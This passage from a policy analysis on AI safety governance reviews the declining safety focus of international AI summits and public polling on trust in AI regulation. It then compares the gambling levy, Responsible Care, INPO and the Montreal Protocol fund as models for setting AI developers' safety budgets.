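France had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and used it to announce €109 billion of private investment in AI. US Vice President JD Vance told the audience that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain then declined to sign the closing statement, which was mainly about inclusive and sustainable AI. India called its 2026 event the AI Impact Summit and focused on adoption and development. CSIS sees the same trend in the American and British institutes, which both dropped "safety" from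 their names.

Some of the early work survived. An international panel led by Yoshua Bengio still produces the scientific report on AI safety that governments commissioned at Bletchley, and the national institutes still work together on testing. This work needs expertise but fairly little money, and it doesn't require governments to restrict their own companies.

Part of the problem is that each summit host sets its own agenda, and no permanent staff follow up on what governments promised at the last summit. A small secretariat could publish a list of unmet promises before each summit, much as METR did for companies. That would make abandoning a promise more embarrassing, but it couldn't make governments care about safety when they are competing for investment.

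### Whom does the public trust?

Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. He doesn't name the pollster, but the figures closely match a 2025 Gallup survey. Gallup asked people whether they preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, or to develop AI quickly, even if that meant fewer rules. The question included data security, which many people support for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk, and it wasn't about who should set a company's safety budget.

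People can want AI rules without trusting the government to write them. CBS News found in 2026 that nearly two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably not make sure that people use AI appropriately. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, 62% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. A similar share, 59%, had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In the Gallup survey, more people wanted independent experts to test AI systems than wanted the government or the companies to do it.

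An international decision would also face public distrust. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, 37% the United States and 27% China. The United States and China have most of the world's AI compute and could do most to make an agreement work, but an agreement they made alone would start with little public confidence elsewhere.

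## What happened when other industries faced the same choice

No government has yet set an AI developer's safety budget, but other industries have tried several of the arrangements proposed for AI. British gambling companies used to choose how much they gave to reduce gambling harm, and now pay a levy. American chemical companies wrote their own safety programme. Nuclear operators inspect one another and answer to a regulator. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, rich countries pay into a common fund for poorer ones.

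### British gambling: from donations to a levy

Until April 2025, every licensed gambling company in Britain had to contribute each year to research, education or treatment for gambling harm, but could choose the amount. Some gave as little as £1, according to the UK government's *Statutory levy and online slot stake limits to be introduced*. LabourList's *The politics of the Gambling Levy money* (2026) puts the whole industry's contributions in 2013 at about £6 million. AI companies promised "sufficient resources" in Seoul, which leaves them much the same freedom to choose the amount.

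Contributions grew quickly once ministers took an interest. In July 2019, after meetings with the culture secretary, five of the largest companies promised to raise theirs from 0.1% to 1% of their gross gambling yield, the money they keep after paying out winnings, over four years. The UK government's *Consultation on the structure, distribution and governance of the statutory levy* put the industry's total at around £10 million in 2019 and £50 million in 2023. In 2005, Parliament had given ministers the power to impose a levy. No government had used it, but the companies had to consider that one might.

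The government replaced the voluntary system even though funding had grown fivefold. One problem was that a few companies gave nearly all the money. SBC News' *DCMS points to NHS control of £100m RET levy* (2023) reported that four firms had given 90% of the £42 million donated in 2022.

The other problem was trust. In April 2022 NHS England stopped accepting about £1.2 million a year from GambleAware, the charity that received most of the donations, because the money came voluntarily from the industry. The UK's *Government response to the consultation on the structure, distribution and governance* (2024) says that many people thought the industry influenced how charities spent its money, which damaged trust in treatment and the quality of research. There was also something close to relabelling, as the Gambling Commission, the regulator, found in 2018 that some recipients had no clear link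 to gambling harm. From 2020 it counted only donations to organisations on an approved list.

| | Voluntary contributions | Levy, from April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Annual total | About £10 million in 2019; over £53 million in 2022/23 | Just under £120 million in the first year |
| Rate | Each company's choice | 1.1% of yield for online gambling, 0.5% for casinos and betting shops, 0.1 or 0.2% for most others |
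| Who allocates the money | Companies choose the recipients | Health bodies and the Scottish and Welsh governments: 50% for treatment, 30% for prevention. A public research funder and the regulator: 20% for research |

The UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* gives the first-year total and the final rates. The levy is small, at about 0.7% of the £17.5 billion industry yield that Evans (2026) reports in *UK gambling yield up 4% to £17.5bn*. But it raised nearly £20 million more than the top of the £90–100 million range the government had expected.

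The government based that target on what similar services cost in other areas of health. It admitted that the evidence was too limited to work out how much funding was needed to address gambling harm, or to predict how much a given project would reduce it. It plans to review the levy by 2030.

It is not yet known whether the levy has reduced harm. In the Gambling Commission's survey, the share of people with a gambling problem was 2.5% in the first edition and 2.4% in 2025, but most of the new money had not yet reached anyone. Racing Post's *Are you a man aged 55 or older?* also disputes the survey's method. Arguments about independence have continued even though companies no longer make the decision. LabourList complains that officials refused prevention money to some newer charities while accepting older ones that had built up reserves from industry donations.

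It would be much harder to work out how much to spend on AI safety. British officials setting the gambling levy could borrow figures from other health services, and half of that levy pays to treat people already harmed. Treatment would be of little use after the worst AI catastrophes, so an AI levy would have to pay mainly for prevention. Prevention was also the part of the gambling levy for which the government took longest to decide who should spend the money.

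### Chemicals: a safety programme without penalties

In December 1984, gas leaking from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later created a programme called Responsible Care. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) dates the programme to 1989 and describes it as a response to the industry's poor public image.

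The programme had much in common with AI companies' safety frameworks. Managers had to assess the risk of accidents, write an emergency plan, train their staff and talk to the surrounding community. But Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, point out that the programme did not require any particular technology or level of performance.

Lenox discusses three ways such a programme can fail. The dirtiest companies may be the keenest to join, because they gain most from the badge (adverse selection). A company may make less effort once it has joined (moral hazard). And since the public judges the industry as a whole, each company can benefit from the better reputation that other companies' efforts have earned (free riding).

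King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database of the toxic chemical releases that factories must report. They compared chemical companies that were members with those that were not, from 1987 to 1996, a period that began before the programme did, and allowed for differences in size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and may have improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

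The programme could easily have looked like a success if its members had not been compared with non-members. The whole industry was getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production, as Lenox explained in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). A member could therefore truthfully report progress that it would have made anyway.

In two later studies, both published in 2013, the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to correct for the fact that companies had chosen whether to join. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16%. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* estimated that membership cut the likelihood of an accident by more than two-thirds.

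Externalities could explain the difference. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and may kill its staff, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If that is right, Responsible Care helped companies do what they already had good reason to do, and failed where their interests differed from the public's.

The association tightened the programme after King and Lenox's study. By 2002 it had replaced the original codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. It later required outside certification of the management system too. King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, the research directly helped the programme achieve its promise. That is good evidence that the criticism affected the rules, but weaker evidence that certification reduced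 pollution. The 2013 pollution study ends in 2001, before certification, and the accident study in 2005, when certification was still new.

The comparison may be too pessimistic about AI because so few firms develop frontier models. The chemical association had more than a hundred members, many of them unknown to the public, so a careless one could go unnoticed. Journalists, customers and governments can watch each of the half a dozen frontier developers, but they have nothing like the Toxics Release Inventory, so they would struggle to tell whether a programme was working.

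### Nuclear power: operators that inspect each other

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A panel appointed by President Carter recommended that the industry set up a body to improve its own safety, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). The industry then created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the utilities fund themselves.

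INPO sends teams of experienced operators, some of them on loan from other companies, to inspect each plant against standards the industry helped to write. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO then graded the plants and revealed the grades at a private meeting of chief executives, where those whose plants did badly had to face the others. INPO keeps its reports confidential, which makes operators more willing to admit mistakes but prevents the public from judging the inspections.

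Nuclear utilities have an unusually strong reason to care about each other's plants. According to an account from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the industry recognised that one operator's actions affect them all. Utilities also have a financial reason under the Price-Anderson Act. If an accident costs more than the plant's liability insurance covers, the owners of every other reactor in the country have to help pay, up to a combined total of roughly $16 billion.

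Insurers put pressure on individual plants as well. Devanney writes in *Why is INPO far more effective* that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Devanney is a fierce critic of the NRC and strongly prefers INPO, but the claim is plausible because one insurer, jointly owned by the utilities, covers essentially all the property of American nuclear utilities, according to *A.M. Best Affirms NEIL's Financial Strength and Issuer Credit Ratings* (2020). A plant that lost its cover would have almost no other insurer to turn to.

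INPO never replaced the regulator, the NRC. In 1991 the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the NRC could read INPO's evaluations, but it found no evidence that the NRC relied on them instead of its own inspections. The NRC did sometimes decide not to send out a safety warning because INPO had already sent one.

At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure was not enough until the regulator stepped in. By Rees's account, INPO had pressed the plant's owner to improve for years, with little success. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. With the company now losing money on the closed plant, INPO sent its board a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's leaders soon left.

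American reactors did become more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns, which often follow a fault or an operator's mistake, fell from about seven a year at a typical reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it is hard to say how much, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. Every nuclear utility joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as they did for chemicals.

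The system has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's had caught the damage in time.

After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. The commission's co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said any new body would supplement strong federal regulation. The oil industry then put its new safety centre inside its main lobby group, the American Petroleum Institute, although the commission had warned that the lobby group was a poor choice.

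AI developers compete so closely that they would find it hard to copy the peer inspections run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Most nuclear utilities had regional monopolies when they founded INPO, so an operator lost nothing by helping another run its plant better. An inspector on loan from a rival AI developer would see valuable trade secrets. INPO's inspectors also knew what a well-run reactor looked like, and that changed slowly. AI developers are still working out what good practice is, and they replace their models every few months.

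### The Montreal Protocol: a common fund

Countries agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Poorer countries had done little to cause the damage and could not easily afford to convert their factories, so in 1990 the members created a Multilateral Fund. Mint's *Kigali Amendment at 10* explains that the fund pays only the agreed additional cost of complying with the treaty. For example, if a refrigerator factory would have replaced a machine anyway, the fund should pay only the extra cost of one that works with a safer chemical.

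Countries negotiate the fund's size every three years. First they ask an expert panel to estimate what compliance will cost, as they did for the coming period in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/6*. Developed countries then share the cost roughly in proportion to their United Nations contributions, which depend mainly on national income.

The estimate is not binding. The panel put the need for 2027–2029 at $1.230–1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding*. The Ozone Secretariat reported that countries settled on $695 million in November 2026, including $335 million left over from earlier periods. The total is just over half the panel's lowest figure and 28% less than the record $965 million for 2024–2026 cited in KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions*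 (2026).

According to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, the United States had argued that the previous amount was too high and that the fund was unlikely to approve projects worth much more than half of it. The large sum left over partly supports that argument. Still, the result shows that donors can cut an international fund sharply even when its record is excellent. The new total is about $232 million a year, close to the lowest estimate of what Anthropic alone spends on safety compute.

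An executive committee approves the projects. It has seven members from developed countries and seven from developing ones. If they cannot agree, a decision needs a two-thirds majority that includes most of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can outvote the other. UN agencies and the World Bank help countries carry out the projects, many of which are small. Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects* reports that the UN's industrial development agency won approval at the committee's latest meeting for 43 projects in 22 countries, at a total cost of $14 million.

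Under the Montreal Protocol, countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, and the ozone layer is recovering. In 2016 they extended the treaty to HFCs, replacement chemicals that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. *The Kigali Amendment* (Ozone Secretariat, 2026) reports that almost all members have met their first HFC targets, and that the treaty's fund has approved $174.5 million for the first stage of plans to cut HFCs in 91 countries.

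The fund was only partly responsible for this. Durwood Zaelke, who heads a group that campaigns for climate action, told Mint that binding schedules gave manufacturers a reason to invest in substitutes, because they knew when the market for the old chemicals would shrink. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that didn't join. Without the fund, though, many poorer countries would have had much less reason to accept the schedules.

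Outsiders can check compliance by measuring the air. Scientists have found more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, than countries' reports can account for. In November 2026 the members responded only by encouraging countries to share data and asking for more analysis, so even good evidence of a problem doesn't guarantee enforcement. Still, the measurements showed members that there was a discrepancy to explain, whereas air sampling couldn't reveal a secret AI training run.

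AI's military value is the biggest obstacle to repeating the Montreal Protocol's success. Countries gave up little power by replacing the chemicals in their refrigerators, and chemical companies could make money from the substitutes. Governments think AI may decide wars, so although they might contribute to safety research on the same terms as the Multilateral Fund, they are much less likely to accept the binding limits that made the fund effective.

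### When each arrangement worked

| Arrangement | Result | Conditions that helped |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary gambling contributions | Five times as much money in four years | A few firms dominated the industry, and ministers could impose a levy if they refused |
| Gambling levy | More than twice as much again, from nearly every company | The regulator could measure each company's yield, and public bodies could do the work |
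| Responsible Care | Probably fewer accidents, but no clear cut in pollution | Companies bore much of the cost of their own accidents |
| INPO | Probably safer plants | Owners shared the cost of accidents and barely competed, and the regulator could close a plant |
| Multilateral Fund | Poorer countries met binding targets | Substitutes existed, donors and recipients shared control, and scientists could measure the results |

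Each of the industry-run schemes worked better when someone outside the industry could compel companies to act. King similarly concludes in the Tuck article that successful programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline their members, and that many have third parties check compliance. The threat of regulation can work without a new law, as it did for gambling contributions between 2019 and 2023, but only if companies think the government might carry it out.

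None of the four industries set its budget by weighing the cost of prevention against the harm it would avoid, which is the method used in the economic models described earlier. Responsible Care and INPO did not set safety budgets for their members, and British officials copied prices from other health services. The Multilateral Fund had the best basis for a budget, because countries had already agreed which chemicals to give up and by when, and experts could add up the cost of phasing them out. To estimate the cost of an AI safety fund in the same way, governments would first have to agree on what it should achieve.
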